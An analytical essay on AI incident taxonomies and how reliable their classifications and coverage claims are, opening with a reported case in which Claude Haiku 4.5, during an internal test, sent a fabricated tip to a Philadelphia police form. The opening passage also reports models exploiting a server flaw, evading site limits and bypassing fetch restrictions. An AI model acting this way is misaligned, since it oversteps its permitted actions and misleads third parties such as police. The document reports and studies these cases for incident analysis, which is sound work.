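On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message the model submitted, which claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according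 to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and similar events into four categories, according to what the model did:

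- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages

The Philadelphia police tip is a form submission. Search Engine Journal describes two others, with different causes. An unreleased model filed a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or because it had closed the copy by accident. In another test, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. In the Philadelphia case, the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general. A rule against submitting forms would have filled that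 gap, but an instruction to stop had already failed in the other Haiku test. Cutting off internet access, as Anthropic has since done for all its internal evaluations, would deal with all three. So whether form submission is a good category depends on the control mapped to it.

Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic also describes a common pattern in most of the events, which it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. The tip fits this pattern poorly, because nothing was blocking the model.

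Outside schemes give a wider spread of answers. The labels below are ones that a careful reader could defend from the public facts.

| Scheme | Possible labels for the police tip |
|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Hazard, since the tip misled nobody |
| AI Incident Database definitions | Near harm, and so an incident, if the spam filter is what prevented the harm; otherwise an issue |
| MIT, by cause | AI or human; intentional or unintentional; before or after deployment |
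| GMF, by technical cause | A language model with incomplete instructions, or out of scope |
| MIT, by hazard | False or misleading information, or lack of capability or robustness |
| CSET, by harm | No tangible harm; perhaps an intangible one |
| AI security taxonomy | Out of scope, since nobody attacked the model |
| OWASP, 2025 | Excessive Agency or Misinformation |

Raters could disagree about this incident on all three questions in the MIT causal scheme. The cause could be the AI that sent the tip or the people who wrote its instructions. A rater who picks the AI could call the act intentional, because the model chose to fill in and send the form, or unintentional, because the model seemed to be producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic reads the transcript the second way. The timing could be before or after deployment, because Haiku 4.5 was already publicly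 released but this was an internal test. Of the eight possible combinations of answers, only the two in which a person deliberately caused the event are clearly wrong.

GMF may not apply. Paeth and colleagues explain that it covers technical failures and leaves out harm done by systems working as designed. The model did roughly what its instructions allowed, so a rater would have to decide whether a gap in the instructions is a technical failure.

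Schemes based on harm raise a different dispute over how much harm occurred. Anthropic says the events it has found had minimal real-world impact. But the police, in a statement quoted by AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), said their safeguards did not make it less serious for an AI to present invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". A CSET annotator would find no observable injury or loss and would have to decide whether deceiving a police department is an intangible harm.

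The two kinds of scheme also group cases differently. A rater who chose "AI, unintentional, after deployment" would put the tip in the same class as Air Canada's chatbot. CSET's scheme would put them in different classes, because Jake Moffatt lost money and nobody in Philadelphia did. An author counting past incidents that resemble the police tip could get very different totals from the same database, depending on the scheme.

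Whether the tip counts as covered can also depend on its label. If a rater labels it Misinformation, an OWASP-based framework might rely on a verified database, which wouldn't have stopped the model from sending a form. If the rater labels it Excessive Agency, the framework would limit what the model can do, which is close to what Anthropic did afterwards. A rater who chooses Excessive Agency still has to decide whether the tip counts as detected. Anthropic's review found it 72 days after the model sent it, and the police department's spam filter, which limited the harm, wasn't one of Anthropic's safeguards.

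### Labels from language models

Sorting thousands of incidents by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models. In two of the studies above, models agreed with people more often than the people agreed with each other. This can happen when a model makes fewer mistakes than the people do. Suppose two people each label 85% of yes-or-no cases correctly, a model labels 95% correctly, and all of them make their mistakes independently. If half the right answers are yes, the two people will agree 74.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.49. The model will agree with either person 81.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.63.

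Some of the agreement may also come from raters seeing the model's labels. In the chatbot test, one pairing of the model with a human rater gave a kappa of exactly 1.0, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that the rater may have seen the model's labels. If their average of 0.81 includes that pair, the other three average about 0.75. Zhang and colleagues had a model draft the labels before the two experts reviewed them, so the experts' kappa of 0.74 may partly reflect that both started from the same draft.

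A single comparison also cannot show whether a model's labels are stable. Mengesha and colleagues tested only Claude 3.5 Haiku, in one run, and leave the stability of labels across runs and models to future work. Their program records the exact model used in each run, so others can at least repeat the test.

In *RiskNet*, Zhang and colleagues compared five set-ups on the same incidents, which gives some idea of how much the sorting depends on the model. Three models worked from written instructions alone, and two had also been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples labelled by experts.

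| Label | Accuracy across the five set-ups |
|---|---|
| Whether a human or an AI caused the incident | 65–82% |
| Whether it was intentional | 71–79% |
| Whether it happened before or after deployment | 91–94% |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act (four levels) | 50–54% |

On the first label, the two fine-tuned models scored at least 80% and the others no more than 69%, so fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the spread. The researchers used one of the fine-tuned models to label all 54,386 incidents. It scored 80%, 78% and 94% on the three parts of the causal label. If its errors on the three parts are independent, it gets the whole label right for about 59% of incidents.

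High accuracy can mislead here for the same reason as in the example of the two raters. When models had to pick which of 25 subdomains applied to an incident, those without fine-tuning made the right yes-or-no decision 83–86% of the time. But most subdomains do not apply to any given incident, so a model can score well by nearly always answering no. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and gives no credit for correct noes, the same models scored between 0.07 and 0.10 out of 1, while the fine-tuned models scored 0.56 and 0.58.

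None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better but would still follow the rules in their prompts. Mengesha and colleagues told their model to answer "indeterminate" rather than "false" when in doubt, which is sensible for a search that should not miss anything. An author who told a model to answer "covered" when in doubt would raise the coverage figure without changing the framework. To check for this, an author could run the same incidents through two models and two wordings of the prompt, and report kappa between the sets of labels as well as the totals, because two runs can both report 91% coverage and disagree about which incidents are not covered.

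### What agreement leaves open

Perfect agreement between people and models would not show that the categories are sound. If a scheme sorted incidents by the weekday of the first news report, people and models would agree almost every time, but no company could use the classes to choose a control. The tie-break in the outage study, which picks the cause that comes first in a summary, has a little of the same weakness. Engineers who follow it should reach the same label, but the order of the causes depends on how somebody wrote the summary.

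A model can also learn experts' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take the better scores of their fine-tuned models as a sign that the expert labels contain stable patterns, but those patterns could include consistent mislabelling. The largest subdomain in *RiskNet* is "lack of capability or robustness", with about 20% of incidents. If experts put the mishaps of AI agents there because no class fits better, a model trained on their labels will do the same, and agreement between them will be high. A framework that requires accuracy testing could then count the Philadelphia tip as covered, although the model filled in the form without difficulty and the problem was that it sent the form.

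## Tests that authors run on their own categories

Two raters can agree on every label even if the taxonomy has no class for some failures. To check for missing classes, someone has to sort a body of material into the existing ones and see what doesn't fit. Authors often run this test on their own taxonomies, and several have reported that everything fit. That result could mean that the taxonomy is complete, or that the test is so easy that almost any taxonomy would pass it.

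### 343 classes and no misses

The *AI Failure Periodic Table* (2026), a free software project by the independent developer R. Gatoloai-Faupula, sorts AI failures into 343 classes under seven headings, from errors of knowledge to poor oversight. Each class has a description of its mechanism, a detection method and a list of keywords. The name alludes to how chemists used gaps in their periodic table to predict undiscovered elements. Likewise, a new AI failure should fit a place already in the table.

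Gatoloai-Faupula calls the table "structurally complete against the full 2025–2026 AI frontier" and bases this on a test with 29 sources. They include system cards (the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models), security firms' reports, regulators' notices and research papers. The test had four steps:

1. Software cut the sources into 2,777 chunks of text.
2. A classifier compared the words in each chunk with the keywords of the 343 classes, giving rarer words more weight. A chunk that resembled at least one class was a "hit".
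3. The maintainers read the chunks that hit nothing, to see whether any described an AI failure.
4. They set aside those that did not as boilerplate, such as copyright lines, page headers, references, equations and tables of benchmark scores.

The fourth step removed every chunk without a hit, which is how Gatoloai-Faupula arrives at "100% of substantive content". The project page gives both totals and hits for 22 of the sources, in which 1,818 of 1,985 chunks (92%) were hits.

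| Source | Chunks | Hits | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | 671 | 654 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card | 355 | 342 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 technical report | 146 | 110 | 36 |
| Qwen3 technical report | 120 | 79 | 41 |
| Qwen3Guard report | 107 | 79 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind paper on traps for AI agents | 52 | 31 | 21 |
| Sixteen others | 534 | 523 | 11 |

Leaving out boilerplate such as page numbers is reasonable because it doesn't describe failures. Some other exclusions are more debatable. The maintainers set aside 28 chunks of the report on Qwen3Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, as benchmark tables. But a table of how often a safety filter misses harmful text records failures, even if it doesn't explain them.

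### What a hit means

The project page prints a sample result for the sentence "jailbreak bypassed safety filters". (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.) The classifier's verdict is that the failure is in the table, and its three best matches are:

| Class | What the class is about | Word that produced the match |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning attack | An AI agent that learns to jailbreak another system | jailbreak |
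| Language switch | Using a language other than English to get past filters | filters |
| Safety bypass instructions | Getting round chemical safety measures | safety |

The sentence doesn't mention a learning agent, a foreign language or chemicals, so all three matches are wrong or unsupported. It still counts as a hit because a hit requires only that some class share enough vocabulary with the text.

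With 343 classes, this is easy to achieve by accident. Suppose each class has a 1% chance of matching a given chunk for no good reason, and the chances are independent. The probability that at least one class matches is

$$1 - 0.99^{343} \approx 0.97$$

Even if an irrelevant chunk had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching each class, 29% of irrelevant chunks would match at least one. Nobody has measured the real rate, but the DeepSeek-V3 row suggests that it isn't small. That report mainly describes how engineers designed and trained a language model, yet three-quarters of its chunks matched a class of AI failure. So did 97% of the chunks in the International AI Safety Report, which also covers AI capabilities and possible government responses.

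A direct check would be to run the classifier on text that is about AI but not about failures, such as product announcements or textbooks, and count the hits. The project has 15 automated tests for false alarms. The classifier also returned nothing for the 167 chunks that the maintainers set aside, but those contain material such as equations and copyright lines, which is easy to reject.

### How the figure reaches 100%

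The reported share amounts to this:

$$\text{reported share} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{non-hits judged substantive}}$$

If the reviewers judge that no non-hit is substantive, the result is 100% regardless of the quality of the hits. Gatoloai-Faupula describes individual checks of the non-hits but no comparable check of the hits, which the page defines as the chunks with "actual AI failure signal".

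Suppose a classifier assigns 900 of 1,000 chunks to a failure class, and a review of the other 100 finds only boilerplate. The reported figure is 100%. A review of the 900 hits then finds that 500 are correct, 150 describe a failure but are in the wrong class, and 250 describe no failure. The chunks therefore contain 650 failures, and the classifier placed 77% of them correctly. Reviewing only the misses could not have revealed this, because all the errors were among the hits.

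The rule for new failures also makes it unlikely that any will fall outside the table. Gatoloai-Faupula expects a new failure to fit "as a class, sub-mode, or compound". A sub-mode is a variety of an existing class, and a compound is a combination of classes. Compounds make sense in an incident log because real incidents often have several causes, but in a test of completeness they multiply the places where a case can go. There are 58,653 possible pairs among 343 classes and about 6.7 million sets of three. If Air Canada's chatbot was a script with an out-of-date reply, no model invented anything, but a defender of the table could still file the case as a retrieval failure combined with an oversight failure. A test that allows compounds needs a rule for deciding when a combination leaves out something essential, and the project has none.

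Some of the test material also helped fill the table. The class for deceiving evaluators cites Claude Opus 4.6 as a case study, and that model's system card is one of the 29 test sources. The project page gives no date for fixing the 343 classes before the test, so a reader can't tell how many of the sources had already been used to define the classes.

The project's automated test suite has a similar bias. One part checks that the classifier puts each of 261 outcomes from real case studies in its own class. The software adds a new case to this set only if the classifier already gets it right, so the set can grow without recording a failure. In a later release, Gatoloai-Faupula also reports 100% recall on 49 documented incidents. Recall is the share of true cases that a classifier finds, so a program that answered "yes" to every text would also score 100%.

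### The project's defence

Gatoloai-Faupula does not claim to know every future failure. The stated goal is "not omniscience but structural predictiveness", and the claim stands "unless evidence demonstrates otherwise". Gatoloai-Faupula excludes failures that people cannot observe or describe, and warns that the classifier may miss very short or abstract descriptions and has not been tested in languages other than English.

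The project is also unusually open. Its repository contains the source text, classified chunks and a summary for the sources it ran, and the command to repeat each run. Much of the criticism above is possible only because Gatoloai-Faupula published the partial counts and a sample output. A critic could have two people judge 200 random hits from these files and get a far better figure within a week.

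Users can report a failure that doesn't fit, and Gatoloai-Faupula calls such reports valuable, but the process makes it hard to show that a gap exists. If the classifier returns nothing, the page advises trying the project's search tool before concluding that there is a gap. That tool scores all 343 classes and lists the five closest, so a user will nearly always have candidates. Whoever proposes a gap must then argue that the failure is not a sub-mode or a compound.

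The test shows that the table's keywords overlap heavily with the vocabulary of 29 varied documents, and that the maintainers found no overlooked failure among the leftover chunks. This is useful to anyone who wants a common set of terms for reading safety reports. It provides little evidence about whether the classes are right. Even if the true number of misses in the 2,777 chunks were zero, that would be weak evidence about AI failures in general unless the chunks were a fair sample of them.

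### Building and testing on the same cases

Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, made a smaller claim and stated its main weakness. Kwon had an AI model review five files, each between 100 and 219 lines long, that control what AI agents may do. The review produced 49 findings, which Kwon sorted into four classes of defect that automated checks tend to miss:

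- **Semantic boundary:** the code is valid but breaks the intended rule, as when a permission for one session becomes permanent.
- **Silent failure:** an error produces a normal-looking result, such as "deny", so the rest of the program can't tell that anything went wrong.
- **Missing contract guard:** a comment states a condition, such as that an age is never negative, but nothing enforces it.
- **Dead correctness code:** a safety check that can never be triggered.

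Kwon reports that all 49 findings fit the taxonomy "without residual" and that it is exhaustive for this kind of file. Kwon then acknowledges that the classes came from the same five files, so the result does not extend to new ones. A taxonomy derived from a set of cases will normally fit that set, because its author would have added or widened a class for any case that did not fit.

Even within the five files, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kwon's counts for the four classes are 11, 14, 12 and 4, which total 41 and leave eight findings unaccounted for. Some findings may not be defects, and mistaken findings evidently fit the classes as easily as real ones. A grader who did not know their origin re-examined about 75 findings pooled from this review and a second, less structured one, and found that eight were factually wrong about the code.

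Other reviews of these files also found problems that Kwon does not report classifying. A human reviewer noticed that one document broke off partway through, and the less structured AI review flagged an inefficient algorithm. Neither a truncated document nor slow code that gives the right answer fits any of the four definitions. If Kwon meant the taxonomy to cover all defects in such files, these files already contained counterexamples.

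Kwon's paper also includes an example of an independent test changing a conclusion. In the first experiment, the structured review fully identified two of eight known defects and the less structured one identified none. Kwon repeated the comparison in separate sessions, with a grader who did not know which method had produced which review. The scores were 6 out of 24 and 5 out of 24, and Kwon withdrew the claim that the structured review was better. The four classes have had no comparable test on new files.

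Researchers in other fields face the same problem. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), a study of privacy policies, used classification rules developed on the same policies it analysed. Its researchers disclosed this and made a conservative estimate using only the categories validated against an outside dataset. That estimate kept about 138 instances, or 49% of the total.

### No way to answer "none of these"

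Bajaj (2026) brought in an outsider for *Evaluation Blindness*, a paper named for failures that a system's own monitoring cannot distinguish from normal operation. The paper sorts failures of deployed AI systems into six classes and reports validating them on 50 real-world incidents, but 14 of these are synthetic composites based on anonymised company failures.

| Class | Real incidents | Synthetic incidents |
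|---|---|---|
| Model drift | 4 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 3 |
| Integration | 10 | 3 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 0 |
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 0 |
| Operational | 0 | 6 |

Bajaj leaves the composite incidents out of the main frequency figures and says they were written to fill classes with few public examples. An incident written to fill a class will fit it, so the composites don't test the categories. The operational class has no evidence from public cases.

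Bajaj labelled all 50 incidents, then asked a machine-learning engineer at Meta to label 20 of them using only the descriptions and the six definitions. The engineer chose the same class as Bajaj every time, for a kappa of 1.00. This is good evidence that the definitions are clear, particularly because the engineer found four of the cases ambiguous and still agreed. Two of the four involved invented legal advice or citations, which could belong under model drift because of the cause or under safety and compliance because of the harm, and both people classified them by the harm.

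The exercise could not show that the six classes are enough. Bajaj chose the 20 incidents to cover the five classes that had real cases, so each incident already had a class, and the sample could not include one that fitted nowhere. Bajaj also describes no option for the engineer to reject all six classes, whereas Lambros and Wilson let their classifiers answer "out of scope". One engineer's agreement on 20 cases is also a small check, and Bajaj discloses that the engineer had written a paper Bajaj cites.

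The test had no step for checking whether an incident belonged in an AI taxonomy. Bajaj counts the British Post Office's Horizon scandal as an AI failure, but Horizon was an ordinary accounting system dating from 1999, whose faults led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. The scandal fits Bajaj's idea of a failure that nobody's monitoring caught, but that idea also covers failures that don't involve AI, such as a broken smoke alarm.

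Two other results in the paper are circular in the same way as Kwon's. Bajaj developed a keyword classifier's patterns on the 50 incidents, and the classifier then gave 49 of them the same class as Bajaj had. Bajaj says this score measures consistency, not how the classifier would do on new incidents. Bajaj also scores the new taxonomy and earlier work on their coverage of eight points, giving the new taxonomy 8 and the best earlier work 3. Six of the points are Bajaj's own classes and the other two are the paper's own contributions, so the new taxonomy was certain to score 8.

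### Classes broad enough to hold anything

A taxonomy can also pass such a test because its classes are very wide. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) reports "100% classification coverage" of 133 cases from the AI Incident Database and recommends the taxonomy to auditors as a checklist for completeness. The taxonomy has nine classes, but two of them covered 88% of the cases, with 81 (61%) in Misuse and 36 (27%) in Unreliable Outputs.

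Huwyler defines Misuse as the use of AI for unintended, unethical or malicious purposes. The class includes deepfakes, attacks that plant instructions in a model's input, and employees' unauthorized use of AI tools. Like CSET's "financial loss", the class is too broad to identify which control is needed. Huwyler divides the nine classes into about 50 narrower threats, but the reported result covers only the nine classes. A test of the narrower threats would have been more informative.

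Huwyler doesn't mention a second coder or an option to leave a case unclassified. The paper also describes the test in two conflicting ways. In the method section, the cases run from 2019 to 2025 and the most common classes are Unreliable Outputs and Biases. In the results, the cases run from May to November 2025, Misuse is the most common class, and Biases has a low count. A reader therefore can't tell which incidents the 100% refers to.

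One way to judge a perfect score is to put rival taxonomies through the same test. *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (2026) did this with six taxonomies of customer feedback, and all six passed every standard quality check. Such checks may still catch a very bad taxonomy, but they can't help anyone choose between these six. Neither Gatoloai-Faupula nor Huwyler reports testing a competing list, or a deliberately poor one, on the same material. If nine hastily chosen classes also covered all 133 incidents, Huwyler's result would be very weak evidence that the taxonomy is good.

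### An author's test that produced a miss

Authors can test their own taxonomy fairly by freezing it and then checking it against new failure records. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) did this in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They built a taxonomy of 65 types of failure in AI agents from 397 records in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. After freezing it, they repeated their literature search for July 2025 to September 2026 and found 69 new failure records in 12 studies. Of these, 68 fitted an existing type. They reported the other, which concerned "context collapse", as a candidate for a new type.

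This 98.6% is better evidence than any of the 100% figures above, because the new records had no part in building the types and a record could fail to fit. But all 69 new records came from papers, while three-quarters of the original records came from GitHub, where different failures show up. Badly formatted input, for example, accounts for 65 of the GitHub records and none of those from papers. The test would miss a new kind of failure that developers meet and researchers don't.

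The taxonomy also has general codes for failures that can be traced to the agent or to something outside it, but where it is unclear what went wrong. One such code holds 6.4% of the GitHub records. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 68 records went into general codes, and a record placed there fits the taxonomy only loosely. They say the test does not establish that the list is complete.

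Other researchers have run stricter or looser versions of this test. *Investigating Developer-Reported Software Security Testing Challenges* (2026) uses questions that developers posted after the taxonomy was finished, but counts a question as covered if its main problem fits one or more subcategories. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes a system in which an auditing program sees only texts that were not used to form the categories. The program can leave a text unassigned, and it rates each fit from 1 (a forced guess) to 5 (an obvious match). Categories that average below 3 are listed as weak. On that scale, the match between "jailbreak bypassed safety filters" and a class about chemical safety would presumably score 1, but the Periodic Table counts it as a hit.

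## Checking risk lists and documents against incident records

Incidents that other people recorded are a harder test of a risk list, because the list's writers could not fit a class to each case or leave out the awkward ones. In five studies published in 2025 and 2026, researchers used such incidents to check OWASP's list of security risks, a list of safeguards, the risks that developers describe for their own models, and companies' reports to investors. The share of incidents counted as covered ranged from about 2% to 93% across the studies, and the matching rules explain much of that range.

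### The OWASP candidates and 6,639 incidents

Lambros and Wilson ran the most detailed check, on the 20 candidates for OWASP's 2026 list of risks in language-model applications. They gathered 7,714 incidents and obtained a usable label for 6,639. Of the labeled incidents, 6,297 came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities and read like engineering notes, while the other 342 came from the AIAAIC Repository and read like news stories.

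Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) separately read each incident and either chose one of the 20 candidates or marked the incident out of scope. Their consensus put 2,394 incidents, or 36%, out of scope, including cases in which face recognition misidentified people and hiring tools discriminated.

Lambros and Wilson attribute the 2,394 to the way they collected incidents, not to a fault in the list. They searched the vulnerability databases for AI-related keywords, which also turn up software with no language model, and AIAAIC covers AI harms of every kind. This is a fair defence of a list about language-model applications, but it would not support a claim to cover all documented AI failures, which include discriminatory hiring tools.

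The other 4,245 incidents (64%) fit one of the 20 candidates, but OWASP held back six of those candidates from its published list. One of the six, the use of language models as weapons, accounts for 863 incidents. If that count comes from the same labels, at most 51% of the collection fits the published list.

The accuracy of these shares depends on the accuracy of the labels. Lambros and Wilson estimated precision, the share of a classifier's labels that are right, for each candidate. They used 323 labels that they checked by hand and a reference set of 1,200 incidents that a person had labelled.

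| Candidate | Precision | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection; Supply Chain | 93% | Little |
| Bypassing safeguards through images, video or audio | 44% | A deepfake can also count as misinformation or as a weapon |
| Undermining a model's safeguards through fine-tuning | 33% | They had only one label to check, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 78% |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 31% | Attackers often expose hidden instructions in order to plant better ones, so the incident is also prompt injection |
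| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 13% | The classifier confuses it with data poisoning |

Only about one in eight incidents labelled Vector and Embedding Weaknesses belongs in that category. A company that used the raw count to decide how much to spend on this risk would be relying mostly on mislabelled incidents. The 323 labels that Lambros and Wilson checked all came from security incidents, so they did not measure precision for the 342 AI-harm cases.

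They correct the raw counts with a statistical model. Its central idea is

$$\text{estimated true count} = \text{labelled count} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Suppose the classifier puts 100 incidents in a class, 13% of them correctly, and finds half of the incidents that belong there. The estimate is 100 × 0.13 / 0.5, or 26. The correction is less reliable when nobody has measured one of the inputs. For 16 of the 20 candidates, Lambros and Wilson had no recall figure for AI-harm incidents and assumed about 1%, which on its own would multiply a count by 100. They include this uncertainty in their results, and many candidates have a range of ten or more possible ranks.

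No correction can fix overlap between classes. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is false content, a weapon, and an attack through video, so it could fit three of the 20 candidate classes. Neither the models nor the human reviewer could reliably separate the three. Whichever one the classifier assigns most often will look common, and the other two will look rarer than they are.

### A classifier that cannot reject an incident

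Lambros and Wilson also describe a baseline classifier, the "floor", which puts every incident under one of the 20 candidates and never assigns "out of scope". To test whether a better classifier would change the incident ranking, they ran four other models on the reference set, including the three that had voted on the whole collection.

About 38% of the incidents in the reference set fit none of the candidate categories. The baseline recognised none of these, while one of the other models recognised 49%. The table shows what each model would have reported if asked how many incidents fit the list.

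| Who sorted the 1,200 incidents | Out-of-scope incidents recognised | Share that appears to fit |
|---|---|---|
| The human reviewer | about 456 | 62% |
| One of the four other models | about 223 | 81% |
| The baseline | 0 | 100% |

The 81% figure is correct only if the model rejected no incident that did fit. An author who had only the baseline's output could truthfully write that every incident fell into a class. The author would not see the problem from the overall score either, because the baseline scored highest. Its balanced accuracy, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, was 0.863, compared with 0.69 to 0.74 for the four other models.

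The study's figures come from different classifiers, so anyone quoting them needs to distinguish the two. The count of 2,394 out-of-scope incidents comes from the three-model vote, as do the precision figures, according to the paper. The 0% and the 0.863 come from the baseline. The paper first says that the three models labelled the collection, but later describes the classifier behind the 2026 ranking as unable to assign "out of scope", and it does not fully reconcile the two accounts. If the later account is right, the raw counts for crowded classes such as Misinformation include incidents that fit no class on the list.

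Lambros and Wilson reply that the order of the classes hardly changes. The baseline's ranking has a correlation of 0.918 with the ranking from the reference set, and none of the four other models did clearly better. Lambros and Wilson call these frontier models, but all four date from 2024 or 2025. The similar rankings don't show how much the list covers, because an incident that fits no class lowers the share covered but can leave the order unchanged.

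The 38% figure depends on the judgment of one reviewer, the project's author, who labelled all 1,200 incidents. The reviewer first labelled each incident without seeing the models' votes, and disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer overruled the consensus on 553 incidents, or 46%. So on at least about 350 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer. Some of those changes were probably corrections, and some may have been deference to the models. Lambros and Wilson published the blind labels, the votes and the final decisions, so a second reviewer could check.

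### Expert votes and incident counts

The incident ranking agrees only weakly with the practitioners' vote. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts small disagreements less than large ones, is 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes zero, so the two rankings may agree no more than they would by chance. Five candidates account for the largest disagreements.

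| Candidate | Rank by expert vote | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through the interface to outside tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Language models as weapons | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson give reasons for siding with the experts on several of these. Memory poisoning and attacks on tool interfaces are new, and a list meant to warn people has to include such risks before many incidents have occurred. Developers already defend against prompt injection, so few successful attacks become public, although a very large number of systems are exposed to it. In many of the misinformation incidents, an AI system caused harm without any weakness in a language-model application that an attacker could exploit.

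Each reason is plausible, but together someone could use them to defend almost any expert ranking. They could attribute a low incident count to the threat being new or well defended against, and dismiss a high count as the wrong kind of incident. Lambros and Wilson do not predict how many memory-poisoning incidents should appear by the next edition if the experts are right. With such a prediction, later records could contradict the vote.

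OWASP (2026) advertises the published list as including research "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents". Incident data made up a quarter of the ranking's weight, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the incidents support the order. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is clearer because it mentions both the top ranking and the limited incidents.

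### Responses missing from a list of safeguards

Incident records can also test a list of controls. MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into four categories and 23 subcategories. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) compares this taxonomy with what people did after real incidents. The researchers used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract those actions from 9,705 news articles in the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor, and it found some in 6,893 of them. The model then drafted categories for the actions. The researchers looked for drafts with no counterpart in the MIT taxonomy and added four categories and nine subcategories to it.

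| Category | Added subcategories |
|---|---|
| Operational process controls (already in the taxonomy) | Incident investigation |
| Transparency and accountability controls (already in the taxonomy) | Training and supportive measures |
| Corrective and restrictive actions (new) | Restrictions on a system or feature; limits on its use and access |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions (new) | Court and law enforcement interventions; regulatory policy and legal mandates |
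| Economic, financial and market controls (new) | Compensation and other financial remedies; restrictions on market access |
| Avoidance and denial (new) | Denial and defensive actions |

The Air Canada case alone could illustrate all four new categories. The airline refused the refund, a tribunal ruled against it, Jake Moffatt received compensation, and the airline suspended the chatbot, according to Popchanovska and colleagues. None of these responses appears by name in the original 23 subcategories, perhaps because the frameworks behind them mostly describe what an organisation should do before anything goes wrong.

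The main result, a 67% increase in coverage, is easy to misread. GPT-5-mini assigned 23,994 labels to the extracted actions, 14,365 from the original subcategories and 9,629 from the added ones.

$$\frac{9{,}629}{14{,}365} \approx 67\% \qquad\qquad \frac{9{,}629}{23{,}994} \approx 40\%$$

The 67% is the ratio of new labels to old ones. The new labels make up 40% of the total, so the original taxonomy covered the other 60%. A reader who took 67% as the share the taxonomy missed would think it covered only a third of the responses.

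Even 40% is probably too high an estimate of what was missing. Popchanovska and colleagues built the added subcategories from the same articles they then labelled. Some additions are also similar to old subcategories. A labeller who had only the old list might have put many investigations under "incident response", for instance, instead of the new "incident investigation". The researchers did not label the articles with the original taxonomy plus a "none of these" option, which would have measured the gap directly. Their figures also count labels, about 3.5 per article on average, so they don't show how many incidents involved a response that the old taxonomy lacked.

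The manual checks leave the accuracy of the labels uncertain. The researchers reviewed 300 randomly chosen texts and revised their instructions to the model until they were satisfied, but they report no agreement rate. They report that each category's share of the labels changed by only 1–3% between sets of instructions, but individual articles can change labels while the shares stay steady.

### Is denial a missing safeguard?

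"Avoidance and denial" covers cases where an organisation rejects responsibility for a harm, disputes that it happened, or answers a complaint by repeating its policy. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a way of limiting liability "rather than directly reducing or correcting the underlying harm". Denial is therefore not a control, so a list of safeguards can omit it and still be complete.

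The category does belong in a description of how organisations respond to incidents, which is what the study produced. A regulator might want to know how often companies deny a failure, and might then require them to investigate complaints as a control.

The other additions also need sorting before anyone treats them as gaps. A company's own framework could include shutting down a faulty feature, investigating an incident and compensating victims, but not a lawsuit against the company. A government's framework, however, could rely on courts and fines. The total of 9,629 includes all of these, so it can't show how much a company's list of controls left out.

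The study also does not answer the question in its title, because it records which actions people took but not whether they worked. Suspending the Air Canada chatbot stopped it from misleading anyone else, but an apology or a training course would also get a label, whatever its effect.

### The risks people name and the harms that reach the news

A document can name a class of risk and still give it very little attention. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers describe for their own models, the risks that researchers had listed in the MIT repository, and 869 incidents in the AIID. The developers' risks come from July 2024 versions of model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

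Of 461,181 model cards, 64,116 had a section on risks. In about 85% of those sections, the developer had left the template unfilled or only pointed to another card. The remaining sections contained 37,401 mentions of risks, many of them copies. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to sort the mentions and the incidents into the MIT repository's seven domains.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
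|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

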